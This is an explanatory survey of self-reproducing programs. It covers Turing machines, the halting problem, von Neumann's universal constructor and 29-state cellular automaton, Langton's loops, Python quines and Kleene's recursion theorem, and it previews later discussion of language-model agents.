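# Theories of self-reproducing programs, from von Neumann's automaton to language-model agents

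## Basic concepts and four questions to ask of any self-copying program

A self-reproducing program is a computer program that makes copies of itself that can also copy themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann began the theoretical study of self-reproduction in the late 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build another machine no simpler than itself. Logicians studied programs that have access to their own text, security researchers tried to define the computer virus, and researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike systems, mostly in software) ran self-copying programs in simulated worlds to see whether they would evolve. In the 2020s, language models, the programs behind chatbots, added new cases. These lines of work share a vocabulary, most of which goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing.

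### Programs, data and interpreters

A program is a text of instructions, data is whatever the instructions work on, and an interpreter is whatever carries out the instructions. For example, a file might contain the single line `print(2 + 3)`. A text editor treats the file as twelve characters of data, which it can count, change or copy. The interpreter for the programming language Python runs the same file and displays 5. Whether a text is a program therefore depends on what reads it. An interpreter here can be a processor, an operating system, an abstract machine or even a language model.

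In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) needed an exact account of calculation by rule. He started from a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the process to a few simple steps. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a table that specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write on the square, which way to move and which state comes next.

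The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a tiny example that prints 0101… forever on a blank tape. A blank square counts as 0, and the machine only ever needs two rules:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 1 |

Machines of this kind have only marks and a table, but they can do arithmetic once people agree on how to read the tape. If a block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, the tape for adding 3 and 4 starts with four ones, a 0 and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the gap, fills it with a 1, then moves back and erases one more 1 from the left. Eight ones remain, which stand for 7. Most computer scientists accept that for every problem anyone can compute, some Turing machine computes it. Nobody can prove this, because it equates an informal idea with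 a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

### The universal machine, and why a program can be data

A machine's table is a finite list, so one can write it as a string of letters. In Turing's notation, state number i becomes a D followed by i copies of A, symbol number j becomes a D followed by j copies of C, and R stands for a move to the right. The two rules above become `DADDRDAA;DAADDCRDA;`. Turing then replaced each letter and semicolon with a digit, which turns the whole machine into the number 3133531173113325317.

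With machines described in this form, Turing could design one that reads the descriptions. His universal machine starts with the description of another machine on its tape and prints what that machine would have printed. One region of the tape holds the rules of the machine to imitate, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape, position and state at each step. In each cycle, the universal machine finds the latest entry in the record, compares its state and symbol with each rule until it finds a match, and writes the next entry with the change made. It does this only by finding, marking, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters. Given different rules, the same machine does a different job. An everyday computer is a universal machine in this sense, except that its memory is finite.

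Self-copying depends on a side effect of this design. The tape stores the rules as ordinary letters, so the operation that copies letters can copy the rules too. The machine can therefore follow a description or copy it without following it. Jean-Yves Marion, a computer scientist at the Université de Lorraine, counts this double use of a program as one of the keys to building self-replicating programs. To copy itself, however, a machine must also obtain its own description.

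### The halting problem

Programs can take other programs as input, so we might want a program that answers questions about other programs. The best-known such question is the halting problem: given the text of a program and an input, will the program eventually stop or run forever?

Suppose someone had written a program H that always answers this correctly. Use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and asks H what that program does when its input is its own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. Now feed D its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that D runs forever, so H was wrong. If D loops, H must have answered that D halts, and H was wrong again. So H cannot exist. (Turing's own version was a little different. He wanted his machines to print digits without end, and he proved that no machine can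 tell from a description whether an arbitrary machine does so. The name "halting problem" came in the 1950s.)

The yes-or-no question of whether a program halts is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. People can still often prove whether a particular program halts, and engineers have built tools that prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The question is also decidable for real computers, because a machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier configuration. This is of almost no practical use, however, since a machine with a million on-off parts has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long. "Does this program copy itself?" is also a yes-or-no question about programs, which is why theorists of computer viruses care about undecidability.

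### Language models, prompts and agents

*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the ties between language models and artificial life, describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of text. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour rule by rule. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

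How the model processes a text depends on its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts using a very large body of writing. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill a 200-gigabyte file, which a computer can copy like any other file.

The text a model receives is its prompt, which behaves a good deal like a program. Placing "Translate the following into French" before a paragraph produces a translation, and replacing that instruction with "Summarise the following" produces a summary. The system is therefore a stack of interpreters. A processor runs conventional software, the software reads the weights as data, and the software and weights together respond to the prompt. The top layer is less strict than anything in Turing's paper. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can give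 different results on different runs. The prompt also does not strictly separate instructions from data, since the request to translate and the paragraph to translate reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

A language model alone only produces text, and it does nothing between calls. To let it act, programmers put it in a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands. Suppose the model has to count the files in a folder. It outputs a command that lists them. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, and the model outputs "14". With a longer loop and more tools, the same arrangement can write software or operate a remote computer. An agent is a language model in a harness, with a goal and tools to pursue it.

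It matters a great deal where the weights are stored. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with a large enough computer can download and run the model without asking further permission. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, and a customer's software sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back. If an agent of this second sort is set up on a laptop, the laptop holds only the harness, the prompt and a password for the company's service. Copying those files to another laptop produces two harnesses that call the same weights. Whether there are then two agents depends on what one counts as the agent, and the same problem arises in much simpler cases.

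### Why "it makes a copy of itself" is not a definition

When a user duplicates a file, a photocopier copies a page, a crystal grows or a bacterium divides, there is more of something than before, and what is new resembles what was already there. Most people would say that only the bacterium reproduces itself, but it is surprisingly hard to find the principle behind that judgment.

The page and the file need something else to copy them, but that alone cannot be why they fail, because every candidate needs outside help. A discussion of replication in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who use a Xerox machine care about the text on the sheet and overlook the machine, "even if it does all the work". It applies the same point to genes, the textbook example of self-replicating things. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does not replicate, because it needs elaborate molecular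 machinery to do so. A bacterium carries that machinery with it but still needs food, water and a tolerable temperature.

No operator copies a crystal, so it fails for some other reason. Von Neumann conceded that growing crystals are "self-reproductive by any naive definition" and proposed to require inheritable mutations as well (quoted in Taylor, *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*). *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) instead points to the lack of discernible individuals, since the pattern only gets bigger and it is unclear where the parent ends and the offspring begins. Von Neumann's requirement excludes crystals but not the photocopied page, because every later copy inherits a note written in the page's margin.

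Biologists and philosophers have not settled the matter either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Richard Dawkins held that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, things that copy themselves, while other accounts require only reproduction.

### Four questions

One can get further by describing each case in the same terms and putting off the verdict. Four questions do most of the work:

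1. What is copied?
2. What does the environment supply?
3. Where does variation come from, and do later copies inherit it?
4. What starts the copying?

Much of this comes from Taylor, who separates three questions that people often conflate. The first is how much of the copying procedure the object itself encodes and how much is implicit in the laws of its world. The second is whether the object needs auxiliary machinery besides those laws. The third is how many different variants can each reproduce their own form, which is a fact about a lineage and not about any one member. Taylor does not separately ask what starts the copying. The duplicated file shows why that question is needed, because the file's contents need not play any part in the user's decision to press the key.

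For language models, the hardest of the four questions may be what is copied. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that an agent's weights and architecture are like its genotype and its behaviour is like its phenotype. Elsewhere they consider the model a composite of its training data and the code that implements it. A process could copy the weights without the training data, or the reverse.

The photocopied page illustrates how to answer the four questions. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp's *Who Needs Genomes?* lists photocopying as an example of template reproduction, in which a process builds the offspring by copying the parent directly.

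The copier reproduces only the pattern of marks on one side of the sheet. The environment supplies nearly everything the copying needs: blank sheets, toner, electricity and, most importantly, a machine that can copy any page put on the glass. The page encodes none of the copying procedure.

Variation in a photocopied page comes from accidents, such as a speck of dust on the glass, and from people, such as someone correcting a date by hand. Both kinds of change survive into later copies. A faint watermark may not register, and is then lost in one generation. McMullin and colleagues state the general rule that offspring inherit whatever variation the particular copying process can recognise and preserve. Because the copier accepts any page, there is no limit to the number of distinct pages that can pass on their differences, a condition they call unlimited heredity. However, the page has no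 influence over how successfully it is copied. Taylor points out, about self-copying molecules, that if the surroundings do all the copying, every variant copies equally well, other things being equal, so selection cannot favour any of them.

A person starts the copying by pressing a button, usually for reasons that don't come from the page. But suppose the page is a chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who makes ten copies and posts them. The copier and paper are the same, and copies still inherit smudges, but the words now help to bring about the next copy by persuading a reader. With a yes-or-no definition of self-copying, we would have to classify both pages the same way or explain why they differ. With the four questions, we can say that only the answer about what starts the copying has changed.

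The report takes the cases roughly from the oldest theory to the newest systems. It starts with von Neumann's automaton, followed by quines (programs that print their own source code) and the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, formal definitions of a computer virus, and the self-copying programs of artificial life. It then covers language-model agents that copy their weights, then prompts and worms that spread from one system to another, and finally models that train their own offspring. Autonomy has several meanings in this literature, so the report discusses it separately before applying the older definitions to the newer systems.

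## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

A bacterium produces another bacterium no simpler than itself, and over many generations some lineages of organisms have become far more complicated than their ancestors. In most manufacturing, by contrast, the maker is more complicated than the product, as a car factory is much more complicated than a car. This can seem unavoidable, because a machine that builds X seems to need a plan of X plus the equipment to carry out the plan, which is already more than X.

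Von Neumann wanted to explain self-reproduction by the organisation of parts alone, without appealing to a life force. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* divides his problem into two questions: how a mechanism can produce something at least as complex as itself, and how complexity can keep rising from generation to generation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a historical survey of early self-reproducing machines, he also hoped to use reproduction and evolution to obtain automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems.

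In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2024) stresses that von Neumann called self-replication trivial in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, and that he did not claim to have found the simplest way to achieve it. He was looking for the threshold of complexity above which a machine can build others as complicated as itself or more so, whereas machines below it can build only simpler ones. On Rocha's reading, a machine gets above the threshold by being organised around a stored description that it can both interpret and copy.

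To make the question exact, von Neumann first had to decide what the machines would be made of. A Turing machine would not do, because it only changes marks on a tape and cannot build another machine. In his 1949 lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he imagined an automaton floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it picks up and joins together. He thought only common sense could settle how large the parts should be. If each part were as capable as a whole organism, there would be nothing left to explain, and if each were a single atom, the theorist would get stuck on problems of physics and chemistry.

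Arthur Burks, who edited the book after von Neumann's death, lists the automaton's parts in a later technical report, *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969). They include switches, delays, girders, a sensor, a cutter, a welder and a sort of hand that moves other parts. The tape is also made of girders, arranged in a zigzag. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0.

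### Constructor, copier, control and description

The design has three machines and one passive record. φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X, in whatever code the machines use.

- A is a universal constructor. Given φ(X), for any X, it collects parts and builds X.
- B is a copier. Given any description, it makes another one like it, whatever the description is about.
- C is a control unit, which sets A and B to work in the right order and moves the descriptions between them.

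The constructor A cannot sustain self-reproduction alone. Given its own description, φ(A), it builds a second A but does not copy the description. Without a description, the new A cannot build anything, so the line ends after one generation.

A parts list that also covers its own tape, so that A can build both the machine and the tape, can never be completed. The tape would have to list its own marks along with the parts of A. If it takes ten marks to list one mark, a tape of 1,000 marks needs another 10,000 to list those, then 100,000 more to list the new ones, and so on. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (Walker and Davies, 2012) describes the same regress as a blueprint containing a blueprint, which contains a blueprint, and so on.

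Von Neumann's solution was to leave the description out of the description and copy it separately. The complete system is A + B + C, together with a tape carrying φ(A + B + C). It reproduces in three steps:

1. C passes the tape to B, which makes a copy of it.
2. C passes the tape to A, which builds a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches the copied tape to the new machine and starts it.

There are now two complete systems, and the new one can do everything the old one did. The tape lists only the parts of A, B and C. It needs no entry for itself, because B copies its marks in step 1 without interpreting them. The same marks serve as instructions in step 2. Kleene's recursion theorem, covered in the next section, does much the same thing in software.

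Accounts differ on the number of copies and the order of the steps, but these differences don't affect the logic. Rocha assumes that the machines use up the tapes they work on, so B makes three copies. A uses up one, the offspring gets one and the parent keeps one. In Burks's account, the machine builds first and copies afterwards.

Living cells also use their genetic material in two ways. Enzymes called polymerases copy DNA regardless of what it encodes, while ribosomes build proteins from a transcript of it. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. A few years before his proposal, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had described chromosomes as both plan and builder. Rocha, quoting the biologist Sydney Brenner, uses this mistake to show that the separation between the two roles was far from obvious. Cells match von Neumann's scheme only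 loosely, though. Walker and Davies point out that a ribosome does not directly construct itself and that DNA does not describe the whole cell, since some of what an offspring needs lies in the current state of the parent cell.

Von Neumann also considered a machine without a tape, which would scan its own body and build a copy piece by piece as it went. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* treats this self-examination as a second solution to the problem of how a machine can produce something as complex as itself. Self-examination also poses a difficulty for one of the later definitions.

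### What the offspring inherit

So far the machine can only reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added an extra machine, F (Rocha calls it D), which can do any other job that does not interfere with A, B or C. The parent is now A + B + C + F, with φ(A + B + C + F) on its tape.

The automaton's offspring inherit changes to its description but not changes to its body. If an accident breaks a part of F, the parent can no longer do that part's job, but its offspring can, because A builds them from an undamaged description. If an accident instead alters the tape so that it describes a slightly different machine, F′, in place of F, the parent still has its old F. But B copies the altered tape and A builds from it, so the child is A + B + C + F′ with φ(A + B + C + F′), and so is every later descendant unless another accident occurs.

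An accidental change to the part of the tape that describes A usually leaves the child unable to reproduce. The parent's own A still works, so it builds what the tape describes, which is now a child with a faulty constructor. This constructor might, for example, insert a delay wherever the tape specifies a switch. The child would then have a complete tape but be unable to build a working machine from it. The parent still has the altered tape, so its next child is sterile too. A fault in the description of B produces a child that cannot give its own offspring a usable tape, and a fault in the description of C produces one that does things in the wrong order. Some changes to A, B or C will be harmless, and a few might even be improvements, but every descendant needs these parts to reproduce. Rocha infers that in machines evolved on this plan, the code by which A reads the tape would hardly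 vary, just as the genetic code hardly varies among living things.

Von Neumann's answer to the question about growing complexity is that a parent can build a child more complicated than itself. F′ can be more complicated than F, with a longer description, and A does not have to change because it builds whatever the tape describes. The addition comes from an accidental change to the tape, and selection can then act on it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, thought biological evolution could go on indefinitely because organisms can extend their genetic instructions in this way without having to redesign their basic biochemistry.

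The argument establishes that complexity can rise, but not that it will. The scheme doesn't generate the accidents itself, and it doesn't explain where the first such machine came from, how machines get energy or how they repair themselves.

### The 29-state cellular automaton

The model of floating parts is easy to picture but hard to formalize. To prove anything about it, von Neumann would have needed exact rules for how a hand locates a girder and how a welder locates the place to weld. Burks remarks that such details are too crude to be interesting as mechanics and too distracting for someone studying logic. Von Neumann then turned to a model without moving parts, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

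A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At every tick of a clock all the cells change together, and each cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its neighbours. One rule applies everywhere. Von Neumann used an infinite flat grid of squares, in which a cell's neighbours are the four squares it shares an edge with, and he gave each cell 29 possible states:

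| Kind of state | How many | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Serves as empty space |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in one of four directions; each arrow is either at rest or excited |
| Special transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in the same way, but erases ordinary arrows and confluent cells it fires into |
| Confluent | 4 | Combines, delays and splits pulses |
| Sensitised | 8 | Marks the stages by which a blank cell becomes something else |

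A line of arrows carries pulses like a wire. A short train of pulses sent into a blank cell takes it through a series of sensitised states and turns it into an arrow or a confluent cell, depending on the pattern of pulses. So a machine in this world can build using only signals. It can also demolish, since a special pulse turns an ordinary arrow back into a blank cell.

The tape is a row of cells in which a blank stands for 0 and a downward arrow for 1. To read a cell, the machine sends the pulses 10101 around a loop of wire that passes through the cell. If the cell is an arrow, the whole pattern comes back. If it is blank, it absorbs most of the pulses as it turns into an arrow, and only one comes back. Reading a 0 therefore changes it to a 1, and the machine has to restore the 0 before moving on.

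The machine builds with a constructing arm, a double line of transmission cells that it can lengthen and shorten with pulses. The arm extends across the empty area intended for the offspring and fills in cells as it retreats, so it stays clear of the cells it has already built. When the last cell is in place, the arm injects a starting pulse and withdraws. The offspring must stay at rest until that pulse, because a half-built machine that started running could interfere with its own construction.

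The constructor is universal only in the sense that it can build any machine that starts at rest and whose description is on its tape. No machine can build certain other arrangements of cells, because no earlier state of the grid leads to them. They can exist only in the grid's initial state. Burks also notes that motion is a special case of self-reproduction, because nothing in the grid can move, and shifting a machine requires building a copy elsewhere and destroying the original.

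Von Neumann began the manuscript in the autumn of 1952, worked on it for about a year, and left it unfinished when he died in 1957. In his preface to *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, Burks describes it as a first draft that stops before the construction of the tape unit is complete and contains errors large and small, some of which required considerable redesign. Burks corrected the errors and wrote a final chapter that completes the machine.

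A contemporary estimate put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, far too large for the computers of the 1950s to run. Umberto Pesavento built the first working version with Renato Nobili in 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, by Pesavento, describes how they modified von Neumann's rule. Wires on a flat grid get in each other's way, so von Neumann had used a bulky device to send several coded signals down a shared line. Pesavento added three states, for a total of 32, to let pulses cross, which made the machine much smaller.

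Pesavento's constructor scans its tape repeatedly to read where the new tape should go, measure the tape's length, copy it, and finally interpret it to build the machine. In one demonstration, copying starts at step 168,036, building starts at step 322,390, and the whole construction ends at step 449,127. Von Neumann's argument distinguishes logically between copying the description and interpreting it, and in this run the two happen one after the other.

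Pesavento thought such machines too rigid and too intolerant of faults to be good models of living things. Rocha replies that this confuses the theory with one implementation of it, and reports that von Neumann himself worried that formalising the problem might discard an essential part of it. Rocha seems to be right about the logic, which determines which changes offspring inherit but not how many of those changes are harmless. A more redundant code would make more of them harmless. The grid machine itself, however, does not demonstrate evolution, because its rule is deterministic and, as *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* observes, nothing in its world produces variation.

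### Which kinds of copying are trivial?

Once one has a grid and a rule, self-copying patterns are embarrassingly easy to find. In 1962 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed a simple criterion: a pattern surrounded by empty space replicates itself if, for any number N, there comes a time when the grid contains at least N copies of it. Now take a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and let every cell become the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Starting from the pattern 1011, two steps are enough:

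```
  1011
 100111
10111011
```

There are now two copies side by side. With more time, the number of copies grows without limit. The pattern meets Moore's criterion even though it has no copying mechanism of its own, because the grid's rule copies every finite pattern in this way.

Burks illustrated the difficulty with an even simpler case, a grid in which any cell switches on if one of its neighbours is on, so that a lit cell "reproduces itself". To keep this from trivialising von Neumann's result, he required a self-reproducing automaton to have some minimum complexity, which he set by requiring that it also be a Turing machine. A universal computer fits into the 29-state grid and can be joined to the universal constructor. With its own description on the tape, the combined machine reproduces itself and meets Burks's requirement.

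Requiring a self-reproducing automaton to be a universal computer safely excludes trivial cases, but it doesn't test the copying itself. Pesavento notes that von Neumann had already pointed out that a universal constructor does not need a Turing machine as a component, so the computer may add complexity that plays no part in the copying. The requirement also looks too strong, since few people would demand proof that a bacterium is a universal computer before saying that it reproduces.

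Christopher Langton, who later founded artificial life as a field, made the second complaint in 1984 and supported it with a self-replicating loop. The loop occupies 86 cells in a grid with eight states per cell, whereas von Neumann's design occupies at least tens of thousands of cells. Its description is a train of signals circulating in a closed channel sheathed by protective cells. The loop executes these signals to build a new loop and also copies them into it. It cannot compute arbitrary functions or build arbitrary machines. Langton kept von Neumann's double use of the description and made it his criterion for self-reproduction. The system must copy instructions to its offspring without interpreting them, and something must execute those instructions to produce the offspring's body.

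Langton's criterion admits bacteria but excludes the row 1011, which has no instructions to execute, and the photocopied page, whose text plays no part in building the new sheet. It also excludes machines that reproduce by examining themselves, because they have no separate instructions to copy. It is hard to see why a machine that scans itself and builds a copy should not count as self-reproducing if one that works from a tape does.

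Other researchers then made the loops smaller. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, list a 12-cell loop and a five-cell replicator, each in a grid with six states. At five cells, it is hard to tell whether a pattern carries out instructions or a cleverly chosen rule simply copies it. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* argues that such replicators are barely distinguishable from trivial ones, and that they seem complex only to an observer who knows how people arrived at them. The review also criticizes the opposite line of work, which attached extra computing power to Langton's loops, because the loops did not use that power to replicate or to evolve anything.

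The review prefers von Neumann's own requirement that mutations be inheritable. Langton's original loop fails this requirement because it makes exact copies and has no viable variants. The evoloop, a descendant from 1999, passes both tests. But the inheritance requirement still admits some cases one would want to exclude. If 1011 is changed to 1001 and the adding rule runs for two steps, the result is 10011001, in which both copies inherit the change, as photocopies would. The review acknowledges that the criterion guarantees only that something *could* take part in evolution, not that any interesting evolution would follow.

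Walker and Davies distinguish trivial from non-trivial replicators by their algorithmic information, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies a thing. A crystal has very little, since a short program can give one unit and the rule for repeating it. They call a replicator trivial if an algorithm much smaller than the replicator can specify it, and non-trivial if it needs instructions about as complex as itself. They count crystals, viruses, computer viruses and molecules that copy themselves without enzymes as trivial.

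Taken literally, the measure does not produce that list. A page of random digits is maximally incompressible, yet a photocopier can copy it. A computer virus need not be very compressible either. Walker and Davies give a further condition that accounts for the list better. Trivial replicators rely on the physics of their surroundings to copy them, whereas a non-trivial one contains a constructor that could build any object in its class from the right instructions. Langton's loop would then be trivial, because it can build only loops. Walker and Davies also accept that trivial replicators can undergo Darwinian evolution, so they draw the line between trivial and non-trivial in a different place from von Neumann.

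Three cases are enough to show how far the criteria disagree:

| Criterion | 1011 under the adding rule | Langton's loop | Von Neumann's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore: unlimited copies | Admits | Admits | Admits, if it reproduces repeatedly |
| Von Neumann: copies that can inherit mutations | Admits, read literally | Excludes | Admits |
| Burks: must also be a Turing machine | Excludes | Excludes | Admits, with a computer added |
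| Langton: instructions both copied and executed | Excludes | Admits | Admits |
| Walker and Davies: contains a general constructor | Excludes | Excludes | Admits |

Langton's criterion and von Neumann's fail in opposite ways here. Langton's concerns how the copying happens, von Neumann's concerns what the copies can pass on, and a system can satisfy either without the other. Requiring both properties would exclude both the row and the loop, but would also rule out reproduction by self-examination.

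Burks's requirement raises the question of whether computing power and self-replication are related. Cotler and colleagues prove by counterexample that a world capable of universal computation need not allow self-replicating machines. They had to define precisely when a grid computes, because an elaborate enough scheme for encoding inputs and decoding outputs can do the computing instead of the grid. They call a cellular automaton locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine in a bounded region that grows only as the tape does, with limits on the work that encoding and decoding may take.

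Their counterexample is a one-dimensional world in which Turing machine heads move along the cells. A head marks each cell it leaves with an arrow in its direction of travel, and halts if it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. Within its own territory, a head can compute anything a computer can. But heads cannot pass information to one another, so a head cannot set up a new head to do what it does, or get an existing one to do so. Cotler and colleagues then set a deliberately weak criterion for non-trivial replication, which requires a bounded pattern to change over time and produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. Langton's loop meets this criterion, but nothing in the world of isolated heads does.

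They also show that a stronger property is sufficient. Any cellular automaton that can simulate every other one of the same dimension, cell by cell, supports replicators that are also universal computers. This property is not necessary, since some reversible automata, whose history can be run backwards, support such replicators but cannot simulate every other automaton of the same dimension. It can be hard to determine whether a particular rule supports them. The question is open for Rule 110, a two-colour, one-dimensional automaton that can perform any computation, though Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does.

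The guess that Cotler and colleagues refuted had looked plausible partly because every general-purpose programming language allows quines. In the world of isolated heads, a head can likewise write a description of itself on its stretch of tape, but it cannot make another head to read it. They apply the same distinction to self-copying software in general, where the program copies a description and the interpreter, which the program does not copy, does nearly all the construction.

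## Quines, the recursion theorem and Thompson's compiler

The simplest self-copying software is a quine, a program that takes no input and outputs only its own source code, the text a programmer writes. *Quine (computing)* gives this definition and credits the writer Douglas Hofstadter with coining the name in 1979, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

### From a failed attempt to a working quine

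Putting a program's whole text inside a print statement doesn't produce a quine, because the statement is always longer than the text it prints. In Python, `print('hello')` prints only `hello`. A program that prints `print('hello')` must put all of that in quotation marks inside another `print`, and a program that prints this second program must be longer still. Gladychev, in *Computer Viruses*, illustrates the same problem with a program that expands without end.

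It helps to store the text under a name first:

```
s='print(s)';print(s)
```

This prints `print(s)`, which is the second half of the program. The first half, which defines `s`, is missing. But the program already has the contents of `s` available, so it can insert them into a blank:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

When `%` stands between a string and a value, Python fills a blank in the string with the value. Here `%r` marks the blank and adds quotation marks around whatever goes into it, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The program runs as follows:

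1. The first statement stores the sixteen characters `s=%r;print(s%%s)` under the name `s`.
2. The expression `s%s` starts to work through those characters as a template. It copies `s=` and reaches the blank.
3. It fills the blank with the same sixteen characters, in quotation marks but otherwise unchanged.
4. It copies `;print(s`, turns `%%` into `%`, and copies `s)`.
5. `print` displays the result, which is the line of code above, character for character.

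The string between the quotation marks is data, and the rest is code. The program uses the data twice, once on the left of the percent sign as a template to follow and once on the right as text to copy, much as von Neumann's automaton uses its tape.

The quine also inherits changes in the way von Neumann described. Python ignores anything after a `#`, so adding the comment `# hi` to the end of the program doesn't affect how it runs. The output doesn't include the comment, because the program doesn't read its own code. If one instead adds the comment to the end of the string, the output has it at the end of both the string and the program, and so does every later generation.

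Quines in other languages look different but tend to work the same way. *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) reduces programming to a few operations, such as joining two programs and applying one to another, and classifies every quine they allow. According to Moss, the classification explains why all quines are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". The proof does not cover quines that insert one string into another, like the Python one, so for those the claim rests on inspection.

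### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 Kleene proved the second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can do anything computable with its own text, not only print it as a quine does. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that Kleene stated and fully proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short paper.

Write φ_p(y) for the result of running program p on input y, and φ_p(x, y) if the program takes two inputs. The theorem concerns any computable procedure g that takes two inputs, a program's text and something else. There is always a program that takes only the something else and does what g would do if its first input were that program's own text. In symbols:

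> For every computable g(x, y) there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = g(e, y) for every y.

(If g never finishes on some input, e doesn't finish there either.)

The proof needs one earlier result, the s-m-n theorem, which concerns fixing one of a program's inputs in advance. Take a program that reads x and y and prints x + y. To fix x at 3, delete the instruction that reads x and insert one that sets x to 3. What remains is a program that reads y and prints 3 + y. The s-m-n theorem provides a computable function S that makes this edit for any program p and any value x:

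φ_{S(p, x)}(y) = φ_p(x, y)

S only edits text. It never runs p, so it always finishes. The recursion theorem then takes five steps:

1. Consider the procedure that takes x and y, works out S(x, x), and applies g to the result and y. Both parts are computable, so some program p carries it out: φ_p(x, y) = g(S(x, x), y).
2. Let e = S(p, p). This is p with its own text fixed as its first input.
3. By the s-m-n theorem, φ_e(y) = φ_p(p, y).
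4. By step 1, with p in place of x, φ_p(p, y) = g(S(p, p), y).
5. But S(p, p) is e, so φ_e(y) = g(e, y), which is what the theorem claims.

The program p has a blank, and e is p with the blank filled by p's own text. When e runs, it first fills the blank in p with p's text, which produces the text of e. The string in the Python quine corresponds to p, and `s%s` corresponds to S(p, p). According to Moschovakis, when students asked Kleene how he found the proof, he answered, perhaps facetiously, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property.

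Jones (2013) notes in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* that the proof of the recursion theorem uses no loops and no universal machine. It works even in a tiny language with only assignments and a few operations for taking apart and building lists.

### What a program can do with its own text

If g(x, y) = x, then e prints its own text whatever its input, which makes it a quine. If g(x, y) is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 otherwise, then e outputs 1 when its input is its own text and 0 for any other input.

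A program can also run itself on other inputs. Let g(x, y) be 1 if y is 0, and otherwise y times the result of running x on y − 1. The theorem gives a program e with φ_e(y) = g(e, y), so φ_e(3) = 3 × φ_e(2) = 3 × 2 × φ_e(1) = 3 × 2 × 1 × φ_e(0) = 6. This program computes factorials by calling itself, even in a language with no built-in way for a program to refer to itself. Here g does need a universal machine, to run x.

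If g(x, y) = t(x), where t is any computable change to a text, then e prints an altered version of itself. In Python, with `%d` as a blank for a whole number, one can write:

```
n=0;s='n=%d;s=%r;print(s%%(n+1,s))';print(s%(n+1,s))
```

The output is the same line with `n=1` at the start. Running that line prints one with `n=2`, and so on, so no program in the series prints itself exactly. Replacing both occurrences of `n+1` with `1-n` leaves only two programs, each of which prints the other. Moss points out that such cycles exist at every length, as do endless chains in which all the programs differ. None of these programs is a quine, but it would be odd to define self-copying in a way that includes quines and excludes two programs that differ by one digit and print each other.

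The theorem also gives a short proof that no algorithm can correctly decide whether any given program is a quine. Suppose an algorithm Q could. By the recursion theorem, some program obtains its own text, gives it to Q, and prints nothing if Q answers yes and its own text if Q answers no. Either answer is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that Q is always correct.

A related theorem by Hartley Rogers often appears under Kleene's name, as in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). It states that for any computable function f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. It follows from Kleene's theorem if we let g(x, y) be the result of running f(x) on y. However, *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) cites a 1980 result by Riccardi that under some ways of numbering programs,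 Rogers's theorem holds but Kleene's fails. Kleene's theorem is more useful here because it gives a program access to its own text.

For any task, there is a program that does the task with access to its own text, but neither theorem gives that access to an existing program such as `print(2 + 3)`. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that today's language models have complete access to their own workings.

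### Building one's own text, reading it, and being copied

Kleene's construction is one of several ways for a program's text to end up in a second place, and people often run them together. Real programs rarely use it, since most can just open the file they are stored in:

```
print(open(__file__).read(), end='')
```

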